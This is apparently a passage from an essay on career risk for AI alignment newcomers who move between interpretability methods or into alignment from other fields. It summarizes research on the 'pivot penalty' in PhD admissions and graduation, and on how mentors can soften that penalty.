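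In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of changing direction and to other explanations, such as the timing of rewards. The reviewer also questioned basing the analysis on journals instead of fields.

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied people much closer in age to alignment newcomers, using 171,347 applications to PhD programs at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. They measured how far each applicant's previous degree was from the program by comparing the vocabulary of papers in the two subjects. They found that 38.5% of applicants were changing subject, and that these applicants' chance of admission was on average 0.80 percentage points lower than that of similar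 applicants who stayed in their subject. The typical admission rate was 15%, so this is a relative fall of 5.3%, about the same as having an undergraduate grade average 0.06 points lower.

The gap was larger after admission. At any given time, a student who had changed subject and not yet graduated was 10.7% less likely to graduate than a comparable student who hadn't changed. Xiang and colleagues found no difference in publications or citations, and no sign that people who changed subject were more likely to have exceptional successes that would make up for the risk. They warn that they can't tell whether changing subject caused the delays, because people who change may differ in other ways. The study also covers only one university.

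Other studies disagree about whether changing direction helps a career. *Become a better you* (2021) reports that scientists who moved further from their original subject were more likely to produce work with more impact than before. But it compares each scientist's early papers with later ones, so it would miss anyone who stopped publishing after an unsuccessful change. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* finds that the most productive scientists switch less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average after that. It suggests that some young scientists switch because their first topic was too difficult, in which case low productivity would be causing the switching. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* estimates that a standard increase in specialization raises the impact of a researcher's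 papers by 25.7%, and that the gain is largest early in a career.

These results shouldn't alarm newcomers trained on SAEs much, because the studies mostly measured bigger changes than a switch of method within interpretability. Xiang and colleagues' distance measure runs from 0 for the same subject to 0.84 for the most distant pair in their data, and the average change is 0.305. A common short move, from computer hardware to theoretical computer science, scores 0.07. If the penalty grows in proportion to distance, such a move lowers the chance of admission by about 1.2% and the graduation rate by about 2.6%. Moving from SAEs to linear probes would score zero, since both belong to the same specialty. Hill and colleagues' analysis would probably also register little change, because papers on both methods appear at the same conferences.

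The studies apply much better to the move into alignment. Clarke's move from cancer biology and Rager's from physics are the kind of change of subject that Xiang and colleagues measured. Any career penalty for that move applies whether the person then chooses SAEs or an unpopular method. Someone who later left interpretability for AI governance might face another penalty.

Xiang and colleagues describe the pivot penalty among established scientists as a loss of expertise, reputation and professional contacts tied to their old community. A fellow who switches from SAEs to activation oracles keeps most of her expertise, reputation and contacts, but she loses the benefit of her specialized knowledge of SAEs, and perhaps the standing it gave her.

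They also found a possible remedy. The admission penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender who published in the new field, though the difference was statistically significant on only two of their three measures. For MATS fellows, the closest equivalent to such a recommender is the mentor. When Nanda moved from SAEs to other subjects, his former fellows had a recommender who was already known in the new ones. A fellow whose mentor stays with the fading method or leaves research has to find someone else to vouch for her, and she would be more exposed than the four people described above.
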